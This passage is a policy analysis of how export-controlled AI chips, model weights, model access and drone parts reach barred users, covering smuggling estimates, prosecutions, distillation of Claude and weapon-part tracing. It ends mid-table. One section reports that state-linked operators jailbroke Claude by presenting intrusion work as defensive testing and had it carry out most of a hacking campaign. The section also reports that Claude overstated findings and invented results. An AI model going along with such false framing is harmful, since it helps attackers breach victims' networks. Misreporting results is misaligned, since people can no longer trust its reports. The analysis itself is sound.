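The most detailed estimate, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), puts the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at about 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of all AI computing power in China, and the top of the range would be more than half.

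Epoch counted the chips in two ways, since almost every smuggled chip has to leave a lawful supply chain outside China and then be sold to a buyer in China. The count of diverted chips starts with indictments and news investigations from 2024 and 2025, which together allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents went missing or were bound for China. Epoch reduced that number to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling.

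The size of that last adjustment is a guess. Epoch's middle assumption is that prosecutors and reporters have spotted about 25 per cent of the chips, based partly on estimated detection rates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). It gives the range as 10 to 80 per cent in its main text and 10 to 60 per cent in a note. If 150,000 of the listed H100-equivalents reached China, a detection rate of 80 per cent would imply a total of about 190,000, and a rate of 10 per cent would imply 1.5 million. Those totals are close to the ends of Epoch's interval for this count, which is 180,000 to 1.6 million with a median of 530,000.

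The resale count starts from the Chinese grey market, which reporters can observe because selling these chips is legal in China. For 2024, Epoch multiplied an assumed 38 to 150 dealers by about 200 to 12,000 chips sold per dealer, which gives about 8,000 chips at the low ends and 1.8 million at the high ends. It also added chips that buyers brought in without a dealer, which it thinks were a small share. This count has a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and an even wider interval, from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

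For each count, Epoch drew a random value for every uncertain input, calculated the total, and repeated this many times to get a spread of estimates. It then averaged the draws from the two counts, giving more weight to the diversion count. Averaging narrows the interval, as Epoch acknowledges, but this is justified only if the two counts have different sources of error. Both rely on the same newspapers and some of the same cases, so the real uncertainty is probably wider than the published interval.

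The diversion count also depends heavily on two cases. Servers from the American company Super Micro account for about 141,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents. Chips that appear to be missing from Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, account for another 111,000. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to reporting that Epoch quotes, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing chips may have gone somewhere other than China, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none went there.

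Two earlier estimates are somewhat lower. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made one for CNAS, covering 2024, and Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk extended it through 2025.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 378,000 | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
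| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

Over the two years, Epoch counts 23 per cent more chips than ChinaTalk and 47 per cent more computing power. The gap in computing power is larger because Epoch assumes that more of the chips were recent models. The three estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch modelled its resale count on the CNAS method.

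Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (September 2026) compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, more than a quarter of Epoch's median.

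Smuggling should produce a gap like this, because the exporter has to deceive Malaysian customs while the importer has much less reason to lie to Chinese customs. But trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons. Countries usually record imports by where the goods were made and exports by where they are going, so Malaysia may have listed servers sent through Hong Kong as exports to Hong Kong. Some of the servers may also have contained no restricted chips. The mismatch makes a large flow of chips through Malaysia more likely, but it doesn't establish how many there were.

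Malaysian customs has caught some falsely declared shipments. In June 2026 it seized 72 servers declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026), which gives the value in Singapore dollars. Associated Press' *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes an October seizure of servers declared as electrical parts. Together the two shipments were worth less than 1 per cent of the gap in the trade data.

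### How the schemes worked

The largest prosecution so far is the Super Micro case. In March 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor they call a "fixer". The indictment doesn't name the company, but Reuters and other news organisations identify it as Super Micro.

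Prosecutors allege that the three arranged for a company in South-East Asia to order about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and to pose as their final user. Super Micro sent many of the servers from the United States to Taiwan and then on to the buyer. A shipping firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Of the $2.5 billion of servers the company bought, prosecutors say at least $510 million worth definitely went to China, all within a few weeks in April and May 2025. At the prices Epoch used, the $510 million would be about 29,000 H100-equivalents.

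In August 2025 Super Micro's compliance staff came to check the servers. By then, prosecutors say, the real servers were in China, and the defendants had filled the storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas. They later prepared some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection. Security cameras filmed Sun and a broker using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them onto the replicas.

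Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts of conspiracy: to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). The court has moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges.

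The October 2026 case involves a much smaller business, a technology company near Los Angeles owned by Greg Lui. Agents arrested Lui on 1 October, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). Prosecutors allege that he used false paperwork and shipments through third countries to get more than $300 million of servers to China, and an FBI official said the buyer was the Chinese government. If the allegations are true, his firm moved about an eighth as much, by value, as Super Micro's alleged front company bought in two years.

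In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors in the port city of Keelung indicted nine people over the alleged illegal export of servers containing Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell-generation chip. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*, they allegedly got around the safeguards on sales by Super Micro's Taiwanese subsidiary. The subsidiary sold these servers only to approved buyers, who had to sign a promise not to resell them to barred customers. An order of eight or more servers triggered a site visit.

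A trading firm called Flying Tiger Tech got onto the list, declared that it would install the servers in Taiwan, and ordered 130 of them, with eight chips each, or about 1,000 chips in total. It ordered through Albatron Technology, a listed company that distributes Super Micro's products. The indictment reportedly alleges that this arrangement kept Super Micro from looking closely at Flying Tiger.

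CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* divides smuggling into four stages: buying the chips, evading customs controls, leaving port, and passing through another country. The prosecutions suggest that the purchase is the most important stage to police. Once a seller accepts a false statement about who will use the servers, smugglers can move them as ordinary freight for much of the journey, with paperwork that looks right at every border but the last.

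Smaller quantities move by simpler means. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026, usually as one item in a much larger contract. These numbers are much smaller than Epoch's because C4ADS counted only chips named in public records.

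WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* describes a company in Foshan, in southern China, that advertised 80 servers with B300 chips to Russian customers in October 2026 and said the servers were in Malaysia. The advertisement doesn't prove that the company had them, and WireScreen has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells data to companies that want to avoid such customers. But the offer suggests that some sellers have little fear of American law. In November the same company warned its customers that the new BIS rules could cause problems.

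### Renting abroad

Chinese companies can use advanced chips without smuggling them by renting servers abroad. OODA Loop's *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in early March 2025, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of training data. The engineers' employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in Malaysia, and they planned to train a model on the servers and take the model home.

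Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found signs of Blackwell chips in Chinese models. Those signs would show which hardware the developers had used but not whether it was in China at the time, because renting chips abroad leaves the same traces in a finished model as smuggling them in.

The public figures for rented computing come from individual deals that reporters uncovered. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, collects the main ones:

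- INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre.
- Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion to a Japanese provider for the use of 15,000 B200s, which also belong to the Blackwell generation.
- Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia, in amounts that Tan does not give.

If each Blackwell chip counts as about 2.3 H100s, Tencent's deal comes to about 34,000 H100-equivalents and INF Tech's to about 5,000. Together they equal about 6 per cent of Epoch's median estimate for smuggling. The true total for rented computing must be much higher, because it would include Alibaba, ByteDance and every unreported deal. Tan expects much of South-East Asia's new capacity to serve Chinese customers, who have reserved it for five to seven years at a time. An outsider could count the chips a country imports, but only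 the operators know how much of their capacity Chinese companies rent.

Tan mentions the argument that no single renter has enough chips to matter, and that INF Tech's would be far too few to train a leading model from scratch. That may be true of INF Tech. At 40 per cent of peak speed, its chips would need about a year and a half for a training run of 10^26 operations, while Tencent's would need less than three months. Both deals are well above the November 2026 rule's limit of about 760 H100-equivalents, Tencent's by a factor of about 45.

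There is also a case for not restricting some rentals. American intelligence agencies can legally demand information about foreign customers from American cloud companies, so a Chinese developer that rents from one may reveal what it is working on. Tan suspects that Chinese companies prefer data centres in other countries for this reason, which would mean that Washington learns the least about the rentals that worry it most.

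### Inspections and customer checks

The simplest remedy is to visit more warehouses, but BIS has few people to send. Its 2024 budget was about $191 million, which had to cover both licensing and enforcement. Super Micro's alleged front company bought servers worth 13 times that amount. In 2023, CNAS found that one BIS officer covered the whole of South-East Asia and Australia. Tan cites assessments by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, that checking hardware exports alone already stretched BIS.

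More money would help, but inspectors also need to check the right things. If they only compare serial numbers with a list, they can be fooled by someone who uses a hair dryer to move the labels onto replicas. Turning on servers picked at random would expose any replicas among them, and the sample can be small. If a tenth of a warehouse's servers were fakes, a random sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 96 per cent of the time. Inspectors are limited more by the number of sites to visit and by whether the local government will let an American official in.

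BIS or the seller could also ask for proof of a power supply before the servers leave the factory. At 25 megawatts for 20,000 H100s, the roughly 80,000 chips in the Super Micro case would have needed at least 100 megawatts, and according to prosecutors, the company that ordered them had nowhere near enough capacity to use them. A power connection of that size is harder to fake than a buyer's statement that it is the final user, and the local electricity supplier can confirm whether the connection exists.

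Checks by the seller have a weakness, because the seller profits from the sale. If the charges are true, Liaw deceived the compliance staff of a company he had helped to found. Taiwan's list of approved buyers failed differently, because Super Micro relied on a distributor. Making the manufacturer responsible for the final user, whoever handled the order, would give it a reason to check who its distributors sell to, but it would also make honest small buyers more expensive to serve.

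Stricter enforcement also hurts places that have done nothing wrong. Banking executives said about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stalled by mid-November, as the industry waited for American restrictions (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*).

Enforcing controls on rented chips involves checking the customer instead of inspecting a warehouse. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers this feasible in the near term because a provider can verify a customer's identity and owners without new technology. But a customer whom one provider refuses can rent a little from each of several others. To prevent this, providers would have to share what they know about customers, which competitors rarely want to do.

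Providers can also tell a good deal about what a customer is running without reading its data. Software that looks at power draw and network traffic has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model, in tests on customers who weren't trying to hide anything. That could help a provider check a customer's claim to be running a shopping recommender, which BIS exempts. But nobody has systematically tested the software against a customer who disguises a training run as something else.

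### Chips that report their location

Some members of Congress want the chips themselves to show where they are. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would have given the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require some form of location check on controlled chips before export, without specifying the method. Licence holders would also have had to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had gone somewhere other than its licensed destination or been tampered with.

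GPS works badly inside a data centre, so the usual proposal for checking a chip's location relies on timing. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key built into its hardware and sends back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within ten milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away by cable. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, that rules out mainland China, since even the island of Hainan is almost 1,900 kilometres away. A smuggler could not pass the check by relaying the message to a chip in Shenzhen, because the longer trip would delay the answer.

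Checking a chip's location by its response time works less well near the Chinese border. Hanoi is within about 150 kilometres of China, so a chip there would have to respond in roughly a millisecond to show it was not in China, and ordinary network delays can easily exceed that. Vietnam is on the smuggling routes that C4ADS traced. A skilled attacker might also extract a chip's secret key and have a device in Malaysia respond for it, though doing this to thousands of chips would be slow and costly.

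The easiest way for a smuggler to evade a location check would be to keep the chip offline. An unresponsive chip may be in China, but it may also be in a secure laboratory, in storage or broken. The check therefore helps only if owners have to explain unresponsive chips and BIS has staff to follow up. It would narrow the search for inspectors, because a list of 500 unresponsive chips in one building is much more useful than a list of every importer in Malaysia.

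The check also needs a secure key in each chip, which Nvidia's recent data-centre chips already have. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the company had built optional software that could estimate a chip's location in this way. Making it compulsory would be harder. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over supposed tracking and shutdown features in the H20, and buyers elsewhere may share that suspicion, particularly if they expect the next version to let Washington switch off their chips.

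More ambitious hardware, such as the chips Ansari describes that would count their own operations and stop at a licensed limit, is further away. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that could do some of this, but its owner can access them through the chip's own software. A tamper-resistant version would take 18 months to four years to develop, by one estimate Ansari cites, and about four more years to spread widely enough to matter. None of these features would affect chips already in China. Location checks also wouldn't stop renting, lawful or unlawful, because a chip licensed for Malaysia would pass the check whoever was using it.

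## How weights, model access and sensors reach barred users

Barred users need only one copy of a model's weights, which the developer may already have put online, whereas chip smugglers have to buy and hide every chip. Barred users reach running models through accounts opened under false names, and they get sensors and drone parts mostly through ordinary wholesalers.

### Published, leaked and stolen weights

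Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, including people under sanctions. Weights that companies meant to share with only a few people have also leaked. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta asked some websites to remove their copies, but the files kept circulating. In January 2024 an employee of an early customer of the French company Mistral posted a compressed copy of an older Mistral model, and Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak.

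In both cases the files got out through people the developer had chosen to trust, not through hacking, and a licence rule also relies on choosing whom to trust. Both leaks were discovered immediately because whoever posted the files wanted other people to have them, whereas a spy would keep the theft secret.

Nobody has publicly confirmed that a foreign government has stolen the weights of a leading closed model. In the nearest known case, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, in January 2026 of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China. The files he stole described Google's AI chips and the software that runs its data centres, but didn't include model weights.

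The lack of confirmed thefts of model weights is only weak evidence that none have happened. Copying the weights leaves the originals in place, so the owner may never notice, and a company that does notice has commercial reasons to say nothing. The thief could then run the model in private, leaving outsiders no trace to find. Fear of theft therefore rests on the weights' value and companies' imperfect security, rather than on a record of losses.

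### Learning from another model's answers

A company that can't get a model's weights can still distil the model. It sends the model a large set of questions, keeps the good answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen further. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes this project and others, based on a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and official documents. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction of distillation was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

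Distillers collect reasoning and grades as well as answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek gave Claude finished answers and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led to them. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme. Grades are useful for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well.

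Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on volume. It counts exchanges, each of which is a request and the model's reply.

| Company accused | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for all three companies |
| Moonshot AI | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | As above |
| MiniMax | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 13 million | As above |
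| Alibaba | April to June 2026 | Nearly 29 million | 25,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 |

*Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) describes the letter to American senators that contains the first Alibaba figure. The larger figure appears in The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. The figures cover overlapping periods, so they can't simply be added together. The growth may reflect better detection as well as more distillation.

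These volumes are large for a customer but small for a training run. If each reply had 1,000 tokens, 151 million exchanges would yield about 150 billion tokens. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion, about a hundred times as many. DeepSeek's own 150,000 exchanges would be about a hundred-thousandth of V3's training text. A developer therefore still needs the chips and text to train a capable base model before it can improve that model with Claude's answers. But the Shanghai project used only a few thousand answers, so a small collection can still help teach a particular skill.

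### How much distillation explains

In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI made a much stronger claim. Their joint cybersecurity advisory accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy. The scale shows how much effort the companies made, but it doesn't measure how much their models gained.

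Some of the dates in the agencies' account conflict. The agencies list 12 American models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before at least eight of the 12 existed. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in late September 2025, after the period the agencies describe. The agencies may mean the updated versions that DeepSeek released later in 2025. In that case, most of the list is not evidence of how DeepSeek built the original R1.

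They also say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Because of the June shutdown, Fable 5 had been available for less than three weeks when Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Moonshot could still have collected a lot of data, since Anthropic says that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. But a model as large as Kimi K3 takes months to train, so Fable 5's answers can have influenced only the last stage of training.

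The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the value of the distilled data. At $15 per million tokens, a typical price for a strong model, the replies in DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges would have cost about $2,250. The omission matters only if those replies saved DeepSeek expensive work of its own, or if it took far more from other providers. OpenAI has also told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to harvest its models' outputs, according to Just Security.

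Chinese officials replied to the American complaint at a meeting in Chengdu in July. A US official told Reuters that they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Tian Feng, a former head of the research institute at SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, made a similar point in the state-run *Global Times*. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes him calling the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

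The Chinese officials are right that distillation is a legitimate technique. Anthropic itself agrees and says that leading laboratories routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The American complaint is about how the companies got the answers. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' output to build competitors, and Anthropic doesn't sell to Chinese companies at all. Most of the alleged conduct is therefore a breach of contract by customers who hid who they were. Some of the distillation was lawful, since the agencies' list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to use.

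The US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The public evidence fits their account better, because the alleged volumes are far too small to replace ordinary training. But distillation could account for much of the recent progress in coding and long tasks, the skills Anthropic says the distillers targeted. Z.ai improved GLM-5.3 through further training alone, the stage at which a stronger model's answers help most. Nobody outside the company knows how much of that training used such answers.

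The companies that complain loudest about distillation have an interest in showing that Chinese progress depends on copying, because that makes American export controls look more effective and American models look more valuable. Anthropic also argues that distilling at scale takes advanced chips, so limits on chips restrict distillation too. Training on a model's answers does take such chips, but collecting the answers takes hardly any, because the American company does the computing.

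A better test would be what happens when the supply of answers stops. The agencies advise American companies to alter their responses subtly when they suspect distillation, to make the data less useful. If Chinese models then fell further behind on coding but not on other tasks, the American official would have a much stronger case. The tactic would also harm honest customers whom a company wrongly flagged, who would unknowingly get worse answers.

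Distillation can also help the users that controls most directly target. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes another Reuters review, covering more than 80 papers and patents in which Chinese military researchers used outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models to train defence systems. Such researchers don't necessarily need their own accounts, because anyone who has collected the outputs can pass them on as a file.

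### An espionage campaign run through commercial accounts

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed someone using its coding agent, a version of Claude that can run programs and take many steps by itself, to break into computer networks. It disclosed the campaign that November and attributed it with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how the group built software around the agent and had it do an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The agent scouted the networks of about thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government, found weaknesses, stole passwords and sorted the stolen data, while people stepped in at a few decision points. The group got into a small number of the targets.

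The group did this with ordinary commercial accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell to China, but its checks failed to identify who the customers were. The safeguards inside the model also failed, because the operators convinced Claude that it was doing defensive security testing. A security company testing its client's network would make many of the same requests, so a single request was little evidence of misuse.

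Anthropic detected the campaign from suspicious activity on the accounts. It says it spent the next ten days investigating the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying the victims. By then the group had already broken into some of its targets, so the monitoring limited the damage but didn't prevent it. Still, Anthropic could stop the group from using Claude and had a record of the group's requests. If the group had been running a stolen or downloaded model on its own computers, only the victims could have noticed anything.

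Claude's errors also held the attackers back, because it often overstated its findings or invented results and people had to check its work. Detection was another obstacle, as the British government's National Cyber Security Centre found in March 2026 that attacks by AI models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. Better models may remove both obstacles.

Identity checks are weak partly because of resellers. A reseller opens accounts in a permitted country and passes on requests from customers in a barred one, so the provider sees the reseller's location and payment details. Anthropic describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When the company banned one account, another took its place. In February 2026 Anthropic announced stricter checks on the types of account these networks abused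 most often, but the first campaign it attributes to Alibaba began within about two months.

The second Alibaba campaign was more concentrated. If its 3,500 accounts produced all 151 million exchanges, each sent about 43,000 on average, compared with about 1,200 in the first campaign. Heavy use of a few accounts should be easier to spot, yet the traffic reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day. A provider may be reluctant to cut off customers who look like large businesses until it is sure who they are.

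Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, surveillance and work on conventional weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, the cases had links to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen. The report includes only operations that Anthropic found, so it doesn't show how many the company missed.

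### Foreign parts in recovered weapons

The best evidence on how weapon parts reach barred users comes from wreckage in Ukraine. Conflict Armament Research (CAR), a British organisation, records the markings on parts from recovered weapons and asks the manufacturers where they sent those parts. Hayes's *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (2025), a paper written with CAR for the International Institute for Strategic Studies, covers Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapons.

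CAR analysed a sample of 3,211 parts from Russian missiles and drones. At least 53 per cent of the missile parts and 68 per cent of the drone parts were foreign, while 36 per cent and 7 per cent were Russian. CAR couldn't establish where the rest came from.

The Iranian-designed Shahed-136 and its Russian versions depended even more on foreign parts. CAR examined nearly 2,000 parts from 20 of these drones and identified the brand on more than 1,400. All but 15 were foreign, from companies based in 13 countries other than Russia and Iran. In a North Korean missile that hit Kharkiv in January 2024, investigators found more than 290 parts, all foreign.

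A part's brand shows who designed or sold it, but not necessarily where it was made, and some of the parts were counterfeit. CAR can examine only parts that survive an explosion and reach its investigators. Most of the parts were general electronics, such as voltage regulators and satellite-navigation modules, rather than cameras, so the findings are better evidence about drones as a whole than about thermal sensors.

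Parts from one Kh-69 cruise missile suggest that Russia can sometimes replace foreign components. Of the parts made in 2021, 29 per cent were Russian, compared with 90 per cent of those made in 2023 and 94 per cent of those made in 2024. Russia builds far fewer cruise missiles than Shahed-type drones, so it may be able to make the missile parts itself while still importing parts for the drones, but one missile is too little evidence to confirm this.

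CAR found no evidence that the manufacturers had sold parts for these weapons directly to any of the three countries since the restrictions began. Diversion usually happened later, at a distributor. A chipmaker sells in bulk to a large distributor, which sells to smaller wholesalers and online shops, and one of them sells to a front company or to an arms maker's regular supplier. Most of the parts have no serial number, so nobody can trace a particular one through several sales. Many were ordinary components that needed no licence at the time unless the seller knew about the military use.

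Hayes traces two parts from North Korean missiles. A European company had lawfully exported them to a distributor in Hong Kong, one in 2017 and the other in 2021. The distributor named three Chinese wholesalers as its customers. One of them had attended trade fairs on the border with North Korea since at least 2009, which a careful seller could have discovered.

New sanctions often rerouted the trade without stopping it. KB Navis, a Russian maker of satellite-navigation equipment, stopped buying from Europe immediately after the February 2022 invasion and bought much more from China instead. Another route took less than four months, since a Shahed drone that came down in April 2023 contained a power converter that a Chinese company had made that January.

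The distributors are also the best place to intervene. After more than 1,500 requests for information, CAR found that hundreds of supply chains led back to a handful of large distributors. A government could require those few companies to check their customers more carefully, instead of asking every manufacturer to track millions of cheap parts. Since 2024 the G7 countries and the European Union have published a shared list of 50 customs categories covering the goods that Russia's weapons makers need most. More than 90 per cent of the parts in CAR's comparison of three weapons were on the list. Distributors can use it to decide which orders to question, but it doesn't bind wholesalers in countries that haven't adopted it.

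### China's own controls

China is better placed than the United States to control drone parts. *Drones* (Tollast, 2025), a study for the Royal United Services Institute in London, puts China's share of the world market for multirotor drones at about 80 per cent. In September 2023 China began to require licences to export certain drone engines, radios, lasers and thermal cameras, and it prohibits exports of civilian drones for military use. It has also restricted exports of germanium, a metal used in the lenses of thermal cameras.

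The rules formally treat Russia and Ukraine alike, but Tollast finds that China has made it harder for Ukraine to get parts, including the permanent magnets in drone motors, while the flow to Russia has grown. Ukraine still planned to buy 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025, so the restrictions had not yet cut off its supply. He expects NATO countries that want to build drones without Chinese parts to have more difficulty, since some substitutes cost up to ten times as much.

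The widest known difference between Chinese exports to Russia and to Ukraine is in fibre-optic cable. Some drones trail a thin cable back to the operator, which prevents jamming without self-steering software. In August 2025 China exported 527,865 kilometres of fibre-optic cable to Russia and 116 to Ukraine, according to *Washington Post* figures quoted by Nordsint, an investigative group. At 20 kilometres each, the Russian shipments would supply about 26,000 drones, though Russia also uses fibre for telephone and internet lines. Ukrainian attacks had stopped production at Russia's own fibre plant that April. Ukrainian companies may also buy Chinese cable through other countries, and customs data would not record those purchases as exports to Ukraine.

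In March 2026 Nordsint and The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, published the results of an undercover test. A Nordsint investigator posed as a Russian buyer and told Chinese companies that the goods were for military use. Several offered to sell anyway:

- A company in Nanjing quoted a price for camera pods that see in both visible light and infrared and can track targets automatically.
- A seller of portable radar sent an invoice from a Hong Kong company registered in January 2025 and asked for payment in cryptocurrency.
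- A supplier of radio modems said it had many customers in Russia and sent stock records from a warehouse in Moscow. Russian long-range drones have carried one of its models.
- A fibre company in Hangzhou agreed to supply 500 spools of cable along with AI modules that follow vehicles and people.

The Hangzhou order came to a little over $700,000. At the quoted price, the cable alone would cost about $695,000, so the seller seems to have charged little for the AI. That fits the evidence that target recognition needs only cheap processors.

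An invoice doesn't prove that a company would have delivered, and the investigators don't say how many sellers refused. Russian customs records also show little trade by several of these companies, although traders can misdescribe their goods. The Insider found that one Tianjin firm had shipped more than $10 million of goods to Russia in early 2025, all declared as bicycles and bicycle parts. The offers do show that some Chinese sellers weren't afraid to deal with a buyer who claimed to work for Russia's military. One worried mainly that banks would block the payment.

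Beijing can monitor its own exporters much more closely than Washington can monitor a warehouse in Malaysia. If Ukraine struggles to buy magnets while Russia gets cable by the hundred thousand kilometres, Beijing is most likely choosing when to enforce its rules, which is a different problem from smuggling past a government that is trying to stop it.

### What a single leak costs

| Layer | What one leak provides | Whether anyone can stop it afterwards | Whether anyone sees it |
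|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The chips in one shipment | Sellers can refuse further orders, but the chips keep working | Sometimes, through inspections and trade data |
| Weights | The whole model, in unlimited copies | No | Always if someone publishes the file, perhaps never if a spy keeps it |
| Model access | Answers, until the provider closes the account | Yes, but the user keeps the answers | The provider sees the requests but may not know who sent them |
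| Sensors and drone parts | The parts in one shipment | Sellers can refuse further orders, but the parts keep working | Often only when investigators take a weapon apart |

Controls on physical goods can be useful even when they leak. If a government blocked 90 per cent of an army's thermal cameras, the army could fly only a tenth as many drones at night. Partial protection is much less useful for model weights, because a rival needs to steal them only once. If a developer blocked 90 per cent of attempts to steal its weights, a rival that made ten independent attempts would still have about a 65 per cent chance of getting them.

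Distillation can turn a leak of access into something more like a leak of weights. Anthropic can close every account that Alibaba uses, but it can't remove what Qwen has already learned. If Alibaba then publishes the new model, anyone can download it and use those skills, including people who never had an Anthropic account.

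## Whether controls have held capability back

Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be without U.S. export controls, so researchers have to infer the controls' effect from how much computing power Chinese companies have, whether they act as if it were scarce, and how far their models trail American ones. Critics of the controls point to the strength of Chinese models, and supporters point to the American lead, but neither fact by itself shows how much the controls have held China back.

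Other causes could explain much of this evidence. BIS issued its first chip rule less than two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so there is hardly any earlier period with comparable models for a baseline. Chinese developers also have less money. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about 10 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together, so they would probably buy fewer chips than US firms even without export controls. Beijing has also added to the shortage by leaving licensed H200s waiting in Hong Kong.

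### How much computing power China has

Chinese companies have bought foreign chips lawfully, smuggled them, rented them abroad and bought Chinese ones. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the compute from each source and puts the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 1.8 million and 4.8 million.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
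|---|---|---|
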